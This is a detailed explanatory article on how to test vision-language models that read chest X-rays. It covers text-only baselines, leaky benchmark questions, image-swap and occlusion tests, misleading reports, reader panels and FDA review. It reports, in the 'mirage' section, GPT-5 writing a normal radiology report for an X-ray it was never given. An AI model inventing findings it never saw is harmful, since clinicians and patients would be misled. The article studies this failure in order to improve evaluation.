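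Those guesses work because some diseases are common. Suppose a benchmark asks yes-or-no questions about three findings equally often. Its images show a pneumothorax 10% of the time, tubes or wires 80% of the time and an effusion 50% of the time. A model that knows only these shares can score 90%, 80% and 50% on the three kinds of question, or 73% overall. In general, if $r$ is the share of questions with a given wording whose answer is yes,

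$$\text{best text-only score} = \text{average over questions of } \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

This has the same form as the score ceiling and the image limit, but here $r$ describes the benchmark's mix of questions, not its readers or patients. If each finding is present in half of the images used to test for it, the score a model can get without the image falls to 50%.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. The correct option usually comes from a real report, while a person or program invents the wrong ones, which may differ in length, detail or plausibility. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal questions with only the options shown, and GPT-5.6 still picked the correct one 51.5% of the time. The position of the correct option can matter too. A small Llama model scored 29.2% on these items by choosing option A almost every time,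 because A was correct in 29% of them.

The ReXVQA questions, which GPT-4o wrote from radiology reports, could leak answers in all three ways. More than a third of them ask which finding is absent. Radiologists routinely write that there is no pneumothorax or effusion, so a model that has learned this pattern could favor those options without an image. Pal and colleagues checked that their questions required radiological knowledge, but a text-only model can also have that knowledge.

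A benchmark can be designed so that models score low without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a general benchmark on which models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

### A text-only model in first place

Vision-language models often describe images that nobody gave them. Asadi and colleagues (2026) named this behavior a "mirage", according to *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026). When Asadi's team asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it returned a standard-format report describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality.

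The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the X-rays removed. Its developers had released it about nine months before ReXVQA came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. On questions held back from training, it scored highest, ahead of the leading multimodal models. It also scored higher than the human readers, who had averaged 71% on their sample.

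A model can beat the residents by learning how the questions were written, so the lead held by MedGemma, the best model in the original ReXVQA study, doesn't necessarily mean it read the X-rays better than they did. MedGemma may still have used the X-rays. The text-only model had trained on questions from the same source, which the human readers had not, and other models may not have either. Giving MedGemma the same private questions without the X-rays would show how much of its score depended on the images.

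Models can also do well without special training. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model, on every benchmark, scored more points without images than it gained from having them. These counts do not quite support that, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and gained 40 points with them. In the same counts, the model with the best overall score did worst without images, so a high score need not mean heavy reliance on text.

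The wording of the prompt also affects the score a model gets without the image. In the tests above, the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. When the team told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that when the prompt implies an image is present, the model uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. The model may also have memorized some questions, and may recall the answers more reliably with the usual prompt. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score without images, which fits either explanation. A baseline measured by asking models to guess could therefore be too low.

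### Removing questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, for comparing a chosen group of models. Each model first answers every question without the image. The filter removes any question that at least one model gets right, and all the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.

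With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of these questions may have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if no question contained clues to its answer. With yes-or-no questions, the figure would be 87.5%. Adding more models would raise both figures.

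Other filters reduce this problem. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if models average at least two thirds on it without the image. Three models guessing at random would reach that threshold on about 10% of five-option questions. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) treats a correct answer as luck if the model gave every option a probability below 65%.

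B-Clean can also make the remaining questions unrepresentative. If all the candidate models answer yes when they have no image, the filter removes every question whose correct answer is yes, and a model that always says no then scores 100%. Something similar may have happened with MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with up to five options per question. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, and the model's score with images fell from 61.5% on the full test to 15.4% on the filtered one, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

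For these reasons, Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models outside the group. Within the group, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks after filtering, but their filtered scores differed by only about 5 questions on one and 10 on the other, too few to establish which model uses images better.

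A filter built with one group of models may also fail to remove questions that the next group can guess. GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of the legal questions correctly without seeing them, even though their developers had already removed items until another model, Haiku 4.5, scored only 20.4% from the options alone.

Comparing a filter with random deletion of questions is a useful check. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) did this for a video benchmark. The gap between one model's scores with and without video was 12.4 points. It grew to 16.7 points after removal of 54% of the questions, chosen because a model could exploit them without the video, but stayed at 12.4 when the same number were removed at random. Asadi and colleagues do not report such a comparison for B-Clean.

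Ben-Levi and colleagues raise a different objection. They suggest that some mirages come from cues in the text, while in others the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Cleaning the questions could help only with the first kind. They could partly predict, from the internal activity of two open models, whether an answer given with the image resembled a mirage. But their labels were indirect, and they did not test whether two separate mechanisms cause the behavior. Their predictions became much less accurate when they used B-Clean's rule to decide which answers were not mirages. A model that guesses correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one.

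### Swapping and covering the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, keeping the questions the same while changing the X-rays. Five were multimodal models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a program that received only the image.

The questions fell into three groups. In 452, the finding was present and a radiologist had marked its location with a box. Another 1,400 covered X-rays with and without each finding, in roughly equal numbers. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate.

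The better of the two text-only systems, a version of MedGemma, scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on the group in which every finding was present, because it answered yes to nearly every question. On the 1,400 more evenly divided questions, its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, no better than chance. These figures exclude unanswered questions, including 251 sentence questions to which it responded with a request for the image. Counting every unanswered question as wrong would lower its overall score to 49.8%.

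Testing a multimodal model without the X-ray has limited value. When the team replaced the X-rays with noise or an ordinary photograph, the models that normally used the image answered no to every question about a finding. Their accuracy then equaled the share of questions whose answer was no, so it didn't measure how they use a real X-ray.

#### Two kinds of swap

A better test keeps the wording of the question the same but replaces the X-ray with another patient's. Suppose a model correctly answers yes when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. In a same-label swap, the new X-ray also shows one, so the answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new X-ray does not show one, so the answer should change to no.

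A model that ignores the image never changes its answer when the image is swapped. A model that reacts to irrelevant differences between images changes its answer about as often after a same-label swap as after an opposite-label swap. If answers change more often after an opposite-label swap, the model must be using either the finding itself or something in the image associated with it, such as a chest tube in a patient with a pneumothorax.

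The researchers used the occlusion test to find where in the image that information is. They covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle and measured how often the model's correct answers changed. Because any black rectangle might disturb the model, they then did the same with an area of equal size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The difference between the two rates measures how much the model's correct answers depend on the marked area.

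| System | Correct answers changed by opposite-label swap | Changed by covering the marked area | Changed by covering another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only program | 60% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 54% | 30% | 10% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 18% | 14% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15% | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The swap percentages combine the published results for men and women. Mistral answered too few of the marked cases correctly for the occlusion results to mean much.)

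LLaVA-Med did not use the X-rays at all. Mistral changed some answers, but in a second test on CheXpert images, it did so almost as often when the X-ray was swapped for one with the same label as when it was swapped for one with the opposite label. The other three multimodal models did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed.

The swap test can identify a model that ignores the image, but it cannot show how much of a score comes from perception and how much from text. It therefore doesn't establish that half of those models' correct answers came from the text. The image-only program cannot read the question, yet it kept 40% of its correct answers, because it misreads many X-rays and so often misreads the replacement too. Errors in the labels, which came from software that reads reports, also raise the share of answers kept. If 10% of the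 labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reader would keep about 10% of its answers after an opposite-label swap.

Two radiologists also took the occlusion test, on 100 X-rays. Covering the boxed area changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's, compared with 21% to 28% for the three models that used the image. Radiologists can often infer a finding from the rest of the chest, and the boxes were imperfect. Of 120 sampled boxes, one radiologist judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that 47 did. A model that keeps its answer when the boxed area is covered may therefore still be reading the X-ray.

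A model's confidence does not help identify answers that depend on the marked area. When the researchers covered that area, some correct answers changed and others stayed the same. Every system that used the image had been less confident, on average, in the ones that changed.

### Misleading text

Text can also make a model change an answer that it got right from the image. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) gave six open models chest X-rays with their reports and asked whether each X-ray was normal. Replacing the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis lowered accuracy sharply, while replacing the X-ray made little difference. The report often states the answer, so some of this effect is to be expected.

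In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) separated the effect of the text from the model's ability to read the image. They selected 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, and a radiologist confirmed the main finding in each, correcting the original label in 26. Ten models first chose one of 12 labels for each case using the X-ray alone. The researchers then added either genuine background information or a misleading version that pointed to a different finding, and measured how often each overturned a correct answer.

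| Information added | Overturned by reliable version | Overturned by misleading version | Overturned answers that matched the misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| Earlier report | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Preliminary note | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42% | 62% | 17% |

A misleading reason for the examination overturned 46% of correct answers, but a genuine one overturned 31%, so much of the effect was general instability. The misleading note had a much larger effect beyond this instability. Misleading text also pulled answers toward the particular wrong finding it suggested, whereas misleading images mostly scattered them. If the overturned answers had been spread evenly over the 11 other labels, only 9% would have matched the suggested finding.

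From the X-ray alone, the models chose the confirmed label in only 8% to 36% of cases. Random guessing would have scored 8%, so some of the correct answers that the models changed when given the text must have been lucky guesses. The labels also overlapped, as in CheXthought, so some of the wrong answers may have been different names for the same finding.

Following a note can be sensible for a model that reads X-rays poorly. Accurate preliminary notes, which in effect contained the answer, raised the models' average accuracy to 66%. But the models also followed false notes. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if it conflicted with the text, the misleading note overturned 41% of its correct answers instead of 77%. Merely calling the image the primary evidence made no clear difference. In the main test, models had to answer with a single letter and could not decline, so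 the results may not carry over to models that have room to reason or to write a full report.

### How much room is left for perception?

Lotfinia's reader study shows how the choice of images can remove the room for perception. On the balanced set of 200 X-rays, where the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, the text-only MedGemma said yes to 176 questions, so it could have scored at most 62%. (The radiologists had larger copies of the images, 512 pixels across instead of 224, which may explain some of their lead over the multimodal models.)

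The other 80 X-rays all showed the finding, and the team chose them to vary in how difficult they were for four multimodal models. The three radiologists who read them had a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.62 for the two who read the balanced set. The radiologist who read only these 80 scored highest, but had rated the boxes on 31 of them beforehand, which may have helped. A majority vote of the three scored 76%, while the text-only model scored 84%. The difference could be due to chance, but if a model can do this well without seeing the images, the test cannot show that a model reads X-rays as well as radiologists do.

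Errors in the answer key lower a perfect model's score, which narrows the gap between that score and what a model can get without the image. In the earlier example of two readers who agree on 80% of images and make random errors, a perfect model scored 88.7% on one reader's key and the other reader scored 80%.

| Text-only baseline | Perfect model's lead over baseline | Second reader's lead over baseline |
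|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 points | 30 points |
| 65% | 24 points | 15 points |
| 75% | 14 points | 5 points |
| 85% | 4 points | −5 points |

With a baseline of 75%, a model halfway between the baseline and perfect reading would score about 82%. On 200 questions, that score has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is most of the distance to either the baseline or the score for perfect reading. Rescaling the scores to widen that range would widen the margin of error in proportion.

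A leaky question can even let a text-only model score above the 88.7% limit. The limit assumes that a model cannot tell what the original radiologist wrote, but answer options based on the report can reveal its contents, including its mistakes. If the radiologist missed an effusion and the options suggest that there was none, a model that follows the hint gains a point, while a model that detects the effusion and reports it loses one.

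## How should vision-language models be tested?

A fair test gives the model and several radiologists the same images and information, then scores them all against a reference standard that suits the claim being made. The steps below are in order.

### Match the reference standard to the claim

A panel of readers can test the claim that a model detects visible fluid, because that claim is about the image. The claim that a model detects tuberculosis is about the patient, so testing it requires evidence from outside the X-ray.

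| Claim | Reference standard | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detects tuberculosis | Sputum test or culture | Everyone needs the test, including people with clear X-rays |
| Detects lung nodules | CT scan | Radiation, and few healthy people have had a scan |
| Detects cancer early | The patient's later course | Years of follow-up |
| Detects visible findings | Independent panel of readers | Several readings per image, and the panel's shared misses remain |
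| Writes what a radiologist would write | Original reports | Cheap, but rewards imitation |

Testing a model only on patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan can greatly overstate its sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and the model and the doctors flag the same 60 of them on X-ray. The doctors send 90% of the flagged patients for CT, but only 10% of the others. CT then confirms the disease in 54 patients the model flagged and 4 it missed, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 93% (54 of 58) when it is really 60%.

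Scanning everyone would solve this but would expose many healthy people to radiation. Researchers can instead scan all the flagged patients and a random tenth of the rest, and count each patient in that tenth ten times. The 4 missed cases then count as 40, and the estimate returns to 60%. This estimate is less precise than one from scanning everyone, because it depends heavily on those few patients.

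A panel has to be independent of everything it will judge, so its members should not be among the readers compared with the model or see any AI system's answers. Discussion among the members is worthwhile when one of them can point out something the others missed, such as a fracture, but it made little difference for nodules when Duggan and colleagues compared two panels.

### Collect enough images and fix the questions

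The number of images a test needs depends on the rarest finding that matters. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points either way, a tester needs roughly 250 images that show the finding. In CheXthought, 1.8% of the transcripts mentioned a pneumothorax. At that rate, a tester would need nearly 14,000 unselected X-rays to get 250 with a pneumothorax.

Most testers will therefore add abnormal images. This is reasonable if they report sensitivity and specificity separately and don't present overall accuracy as the accuracy to expect in a hospital. The added cases should include faint abnormalities, since even a weak model would score well on a set of large, obvious pneumothoraces.

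Tests should ask a model for the same kind of output that its users will. If a clinic wants draft reports, the test should ask for reports, because a model that picks the right finding from a list may not mention it unprompted.

The tester should also settle the wording of the prompt on separate practice images. Sharma and colleagues gave MedGemma 1.5 a second attempt at 88 abnormal images on which it had found nothing correct. As a control, they added random image coordinates, which contained no information about the disease, to the prompt. The model then got 41% of those cases right. Some of that was probably luck, since a second attempt at failed questions usually gets a few right. A developer who tried ten prompts on the test images and published the best result would benefit from the same luck.

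The last preparation is to run the test without images, on the model and on a text-only model trained on practice questions from the same source. This takes little effort and gives the baseline for later steps. Swapping in other patients' X-rays then shows whether the model uses the image at all.

### Have several readers do the same task

Radiologists and models should get the same image at the same resolution, along with the same patient history and earlier X-rays. Otherwise the comparison measures differences in information as well as skill.

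CheXthought compared human readers with three VLMs, but apparently gave the humans more information. Three radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset rated written interpretations of 300 X-rays on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The human readers' interpretations averaged 4.81, while those by GPT 5.2, MedGemma 1.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 4.14, 4.13 and 3.89. The human readers could also open the original report, whereas the paper describes giving the models only the images and an outline to follow, so the humans' higher scores could come from better reading, the report or both.

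Testing radiologists under the same conditions as the model can understate their ability, because a radiologist who reads a shrunken image with no patient history may do worse than in practice. A developer who wants to claim that a model could do a radiologist's job also needs to compare it with radiologists who have everything they would have at work.

Four readers per image is a practical number, because the other three can form a majority when one is scored. The CheXthought readers spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each image. At that pace, reading 1,000 images four times each would take about 350 hours. Readers would be faster if they only ticked boxes and didn't explain their reasoning aloud.

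The tester should store each reader's answers separately, because nobody can recover who disagreed with whom from a majority vote alone. This takes almost no extra work.

### Score readers and models against the same people

With four readers, the tester sets one aside and treats the majority answer of the other three as correct. The tester scores both the model and the reader who was set aside against that answer, then repeats this with each of the other readers set aside and averages the results.

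This keeps the answer key equally accurate for the model and the readers. If the tester scored the model against a majority of readers but each reader against one colleague, the model's key would have fewer errors, and the model would look better than it was. In the earlier example of readers who agree on 80% of images, that difference alone would add about six points to the model's score.

Tests should report a separate score for each finding, with a confidence interval. The usual way to estimate the interval is to draw many random samples from the data and measure how much the score changes. Each sample should draw patients rather than images, because X-rays of the same patient resemble one another, and one patient in CheXthought had 91 studies. The samples should also vary the readers, which CheXNet did not do. Even then, four readers are too few to show much about radiologists in general,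 so a broad claim needs more readers, though not every reader has to read every image.

#### A rescaled score

A raw score is hard to interpret if a model can get much of it without the image. A rescaled score places the model between the text-only baseline and the readers:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{text-only baseline}}{\text{readers} - \text{text-only baseline}}$$

If the model scores 73%, the baseline without the image is 50% and the readers average 84%, the rescaled score is (73 − 50)/(84 − 50) = 23/34, or about 0.68. The model's gain over the baseline is about two thirds of the average reader's gain.

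For yes-or-no questions, random errors in the key do not change this rescaled score on average. As calculated earlier, a key that is wrong at random on a share $e$ of the images turns a true accuracy $a$ into a measured score of $e + a(1-2e)$. The difference between two measured scores is therefore the true difference multiplied by $(1-2e)$. That factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels.

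The property holds only if the answer key's errors are unrelated to those of the readers, the model and the text-only baseline. It fails if everyone misses the same faint nodules, or if the wording of the questions reveals the key's mistakes.

The readers' average is a point of comparison that a model can exceed. In the example of readers who agree on 80% of images, with a baseline of 50%, a perfect model has a rescaled score of 1.29, so a developer who treated 1 as the maximum would stop improving the model too early. A score above 1 does not prove better perception, since a model can also reach it by predicting the readers' habits.

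The rescaled score is also imprecise. If the 73% comes from 200 questions, its margin of error alone means the rescaled score could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.86. The rescaled score also depends on the baseline. If a better text-only model scored 60% instead of 50%, the same VLM would drop from 0.68 to 0.54. For these reasons, researchers should always report the three raw scores beside the rescaled one.

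### Keep disagreement in the score

A majority vote treats an image the same whether its three readers agreed or split two to one. Several methods avoid this.

*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky et al., 2020) proposes dividing the average difference between the model's answers and the readers' by the average difference among the readers. If two readers disagree on 20% of images and the model disagrees with a reader on 15%, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the readers than they are to one another. Lovchinsky and colleagues concluded that their models did better than even the best experts in their data on two medical imaging tasks.

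The ratio alone does not support that conclusion. In the earlier example with 100 faint nodules among 1,000 images, two readers disagree on 4.2% of images. A model that misses every faint nodule disagrees with a reader on 3%, which gives an excellent ratio of 0.71, while a perfect model disagrees on 7%, which gives a ratio of 1.67. The ratio is a good measure of how closely a model agrees with a group of readers, but it should not be used to rank models by accuracy without other evidence that the readers are usually right.

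*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz et al., 2025) describes a way to score models when the correct diagnosis is uncertain. Dermatologists had each listed possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. Stutz and colleagues used these lists to estimate how probable each diagnosis was, generated many plausible sets of probabilities, and scored the model on every set, which gave a range of scores instead of a single figure. They found that the usual method, which combines the lists into one answer and treats it as certain, made models look considerably better than the evidence justified.

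A chest X-ray on which two of three readers reported a nodule might count as positive in 60% of the generated answer keys and negative in the rest. A model would then get partial credit for either answer. The method still relies on the readers, so if all three missed a tumor, nearly every generated key would omit it too.

The simplest method is to report agreed and disputed images separately. Suppose three readers are unanimous on 800 of 1,000 images and split two to one on the other 200. Two models both match the majority on 88% of all the images:

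| | Matches on 800 agreed images | Matches on 200 disputed images | All images | Average match with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 88% | 86.7% |
| Model B | 792 (99%) | 88 (44%) | 88% | 88.8% |

Model A contradicts all three readers on 40 images, while Model B does so on only 8. Model A scores higher on the images where the readers disagreed, but the majority answer is less reliable for those images, so Model A's advantage there may mean little.

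#### Why not drop the disputed images?

Some benchmarks keep only images on which readers agreed, as REVEAL-CXR largely did. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier and removes the images on which a radiologist would most want help. Without the disputed images, Model A's score would rise from 88% to 95%, and Model B's from 88% to 99%.

Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, give an example from flood maps. The labels were least reliable near the edges of flooded areas, and a common remedy is to leave those edges out of the score. The model in the example had wrongly marked some dry land as flooded, and almost all of that error lay inside the excluded strip. With the strip excluded, 94.5% of the model's flood predictions appeared correct, compared with 90.8% on corrected labels.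 The difference is small, but they call the result highly misleading because the exclusion removed both the error and most of the usable label.

Testers can make better use of disputed X-rays by concentrating the expensive reference standard on them. A tester who can afford only 150 CT scans could use most of them on patients whose X-rays the readers disagreed on. Some scans should still go to a random sample of patients whose X-rays the readers agreed on, since that is the only way to find what every reader missed.

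### Look for dangerous errors separately

An error in the answer key and a dangerous error by the model each change an accuracy score by one image. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which can be an emergency, and a model misses 10 of them but gets everything else right. If the answer key is wrong at random on 5% of images, a perfect model scores 95.0% and this model scores 94.1%. The margin of error on each score is about 1.4 points, so it would be hard to tell from the scores that the model missed half of the collapsed lungs.

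Reporting sensitivity would not fix this, because the key in this example has about 49 false positives and only 19 true positives. The perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of 28%, and the dangerous one about 14%. Only a more accurate key would help, so for urgent findings someone should confirm every positive label and re-examine every image on which the model and the key differ.

Reviewers who re-examine images on which the model and the answer key disagree should also re-examine a random sample on which the two agree. If they check only the disagreements, they can correct errors in the key that counted against the model but will miss those that counted in its favor, so the model's score will tend to rise with each round of review.

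Averages can also conceal opposite kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues tested MedGemma 1.5 and their own model, CheXthought-VLM, on 300 images from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. Overall accuracy was similar, at 56% and 59%. But MedGemma was right on 70% of the abnormal images and 43% of the normal ones, while CheXthought-VLM was right on 49% and 69%. MedGemma would send many healthy people for further tests, and CheXthought-VLM would miss about half of the disease. (The labels came from reports, so some of these errors may belong to the key.)

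Developers sometimes defend a model by saying that its errors are within the variability of human readers, but such a model can still be wrong on images where every reader agrees. Model A in the table above agreed with a reader on 86.7% of images, exactly as often as two of the readers agreed with each other, yet it contradicted a unanimous panel on 40 images. If those images showed large effusions, the readers' disagreement about faint opacities would not excuse the misses.

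If a model contradicts the unanimous reading of three radiologists on 40 images, the tester can judge whether that is too many by comparing the model with a fourth radiologist who did not help decide which images counted as agreed. Comparing it with the original three would be unfair, because they cannot have contradicted their own unanimous reading. If the fourth radiologist also contradicted them on 40 images, the model would be no worse than a colleague by this measure, but if the fourth contradicted them on only five, the model would have a problem that its average score did not show.

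### Test whether the model can flag disputed images

A model that cannot determine what a difficult image shows might still identify the image as difficult, and a hospital could then send it to a second radiologist. Sharma and colleagues trained CheXthought-VLM to predict, from an image alone, how often readers would disagree about it and how often AI models would disagree with readers. The figures for AI disagreement come from GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5.

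| Finding | Observed: readers with readers | Observed: AI with readers | Observed: AI with AI | Predicted: readers with readers | Predicted: AI with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 29.1% | 27.9% | 37.4% | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 45.3% |
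| Lung opacity | 32.5% | 31.1% | 37.5% | 38.7% | 38.4% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% | 26.6% | 23.3% |
| Consolidation | 32.7% | 23.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 20.3% |
| Edema | 35.1% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Overall | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 35.1% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the predicted rates as closely aligned with the observed ones, which is true overall, but the model misjudged which findings readers disagreed on most. It predicted the most disagreement for "no finding", where readers disagreed least, and slightly less than average for pneumothorax, where they disagreed most. Its predictions of disagreement were off by an average of 6.1 points across the nine findings. Guessing 32% for every finding would have been off by an average of 2.5 points.

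The predictions of disagreement between AI and readers were better. They were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 6.6 for guessing 32% every time, and they put the findings in roughly the right order. The model had apparently learned which findings AI systems and radiologists tend to disagree on.

Neither result shows that the model can identify disputed images, which is what a hospital would need. A program that predicted 32% for every image would get the average almost exactly right but couldn't tell one image from another. A proper test would take the 20% of images with the highest predicted disagreement and measure what share of all disputed images they include. A share of about 20% would be no better than chance, but if it was 60%, a hospital could catch most disputes by sending one image in five to a second reader.

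That test needs more readers per image than most images in CheXthought have, because two readers would agree half the time even on an image that splits radiologists evenly. Five readers would all agree on such an image only 6% of the time.

Flagging the images on which several AI models differ is no substitute for having several radiologists read them. The models disagreed with one another about pneumothorax much less often than they disagreed with readers (20.9% against 34.0%), so they must often have agreed with one another when they differed from the radiologists. For atelectasis, the models disagreed with one another far more often than readers disagreed with one another. These differences don't show in the table's overall rates, where all three observed figures are between 31% and 34%. Some of the difference between models and readers could come from the images, because Sharma and colleagues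 measured disagreement among readers on 300 CheXthought images and the AI rates on 604 images from two other collections.

How cautious radiologists sound is also a weak guide to whether they agree with the original report. In the CheXthought transcripts, the reader sounded confident and agreed with the report, or hedged and differed from it, only 54% of the time. That figure could easily have been around 50% if hedging had nothing to do with agreement.

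Poor image quality is easier to test, because the tester can create it and so knows the right answer. Sharma and colleagues blurred 300 X-rays or reduced their resolution, then checked whether each model mentioned the problem. CheXthought-VLM mentioned it for all of the blurred images and 90% of the low-resolution ones, but MedGemma 1.5 mentioned it for only 20% and 12%. Radiologists hedged more often when image quality was suboptimal, in 84% of transcripts compared with 44% for good images.

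Even a model that flagged every disputed image would not catch disease that all readers miss, because nobody disputes those images. Flagging adds a second opinion where readers are likely to disagree, but a check against CT or the patient's later course is still necessary.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical AI products companies may sell in the United States. Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image* is a public listing of the FDA's rules and clearances for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The company must show that the software improves readers' performance and test enough cases from important groups of patients to give a confidence interval for each group. The labeling must describe situations in which the software may fail. The rule also states that such software is not meant to replace a radiologist or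 recommend a diagnosis.

The central question is therefore whether doctors read better with the software than without it, rather than whether it outperforms them. FDA guidance on these studies describes a design in which several readers each read all the cases. The guidance allows reference standards ranging from biopsy and follow-up scans to a panel's opinion.

In September 2026, the FDA cleared Chest XRay, which draws boxes around nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities of the pleural space and the center of the chest. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a model that learned general patterns from a very large number of X-rays and that developers can adapt to many tasks. It is not a vision-language model, because it answers with boxes instead of text. The European version analyzes more than 2.8 million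 examinations a year. Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) reports the clearance but gives no test results.

More evidence is public for an earlier version of the software. Sectra's product listing, *Chest Xray*, states that the software is cleared in the United States as ChestView US, made by the French company Gleamer and distributed by DeepHealth. The FDA (2025) published a summary of the original version's tests when it cleared that version in February 2025. Innolitics lists version 1.1 as cleared on September 9, 2026.

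Radiologists and emergency doctors each read 240 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. A panel of board-certified American radiologists had decided which findings were present.

| Finding | Gain in AUC: radiologists (95% interval) | Gain in AUC: emergency doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.038 (0.026–0.052) | 0.136 (0.107–0.170) |
| Center of the chest | 0.057 (0.039–0.077) | 0.158 (0.140–0.178) |
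| Consolidation | 0.059 (0.038–0.079) | 0.099 (0.083–0.116) |
| Pleural space | 0.034 (0.019–0.049) | 0.127 (0.078–0.180) |

The study follows several of the steps above. It compares readers under both conditions, reports results for each finding, gives confidence intervals, and separates emergency doctors from radiologists. The separation matters because emergency doctors gained two to four times as much as radiologists on most findings.

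The study's weakness is its answer key. The panel's own misses could hide part of the software's benefit, as happened in the study by Huh and colleagues. The key could also exaggerate the benefit. If the software learned from labels made by similar radiologists, doctors who follow its boxes will agree more with the panel, whether or not they detect more disease. The published summary omits the number of readers and how the panel resolved its disagreements.

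Gleamer also tested the software by itself on 3,884 cases. The software draws a dotted box when it is fairly confident and a solid one when it is very confident. Counting both kinds, it detected 83% of nodules and raised a false alarm in 4.4% of the cases without a nodule. Counting only solid boxes, it detected 48% and raised a false alarm in 0.6%. Publishing results at both thresholds lets a hospital see how many detections it would lose by ignoring the dotted boxes. These figures may not hold for the 2026 version.

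A similar study tested another chest X-ray product, qXR-Detect, with 18 readers and 301 cases. According to Innolitics, the readers' AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.872 with the software, and their false alarms fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. The readers included radiologists, emergency doctors and family doctors, so the small average gain may hide larger differences between them.

Vision-language models are harder to fit into this system. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that Cognita CXR, a vision-language model that drafts reports, received the FDA's breakthrough device designation in March 2026. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that an Aidoc feature that would draft preliminary reports on more than 100 findings received it in June. The designation gives a company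 closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review, but it is not a clearance. The only result Hall gives for Cognita CXR is a preliminary 18% improvement in efficiency, which does not measure what the model misses.

The FDA has acknowledged that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, and MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* reports that the agency is considering benchmarks as part of its review. If it adopts them, errors in their answer keys could affect which products reach patients. Accurate keys would be expensive, because at about 250 positive examples per finding, testing a model on 100 findings would require 25,000 confirmed positives, although one image can supply several. A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring that many positives only for findings that are dangerous to miss, and accepting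 wider margins of error for the rest.
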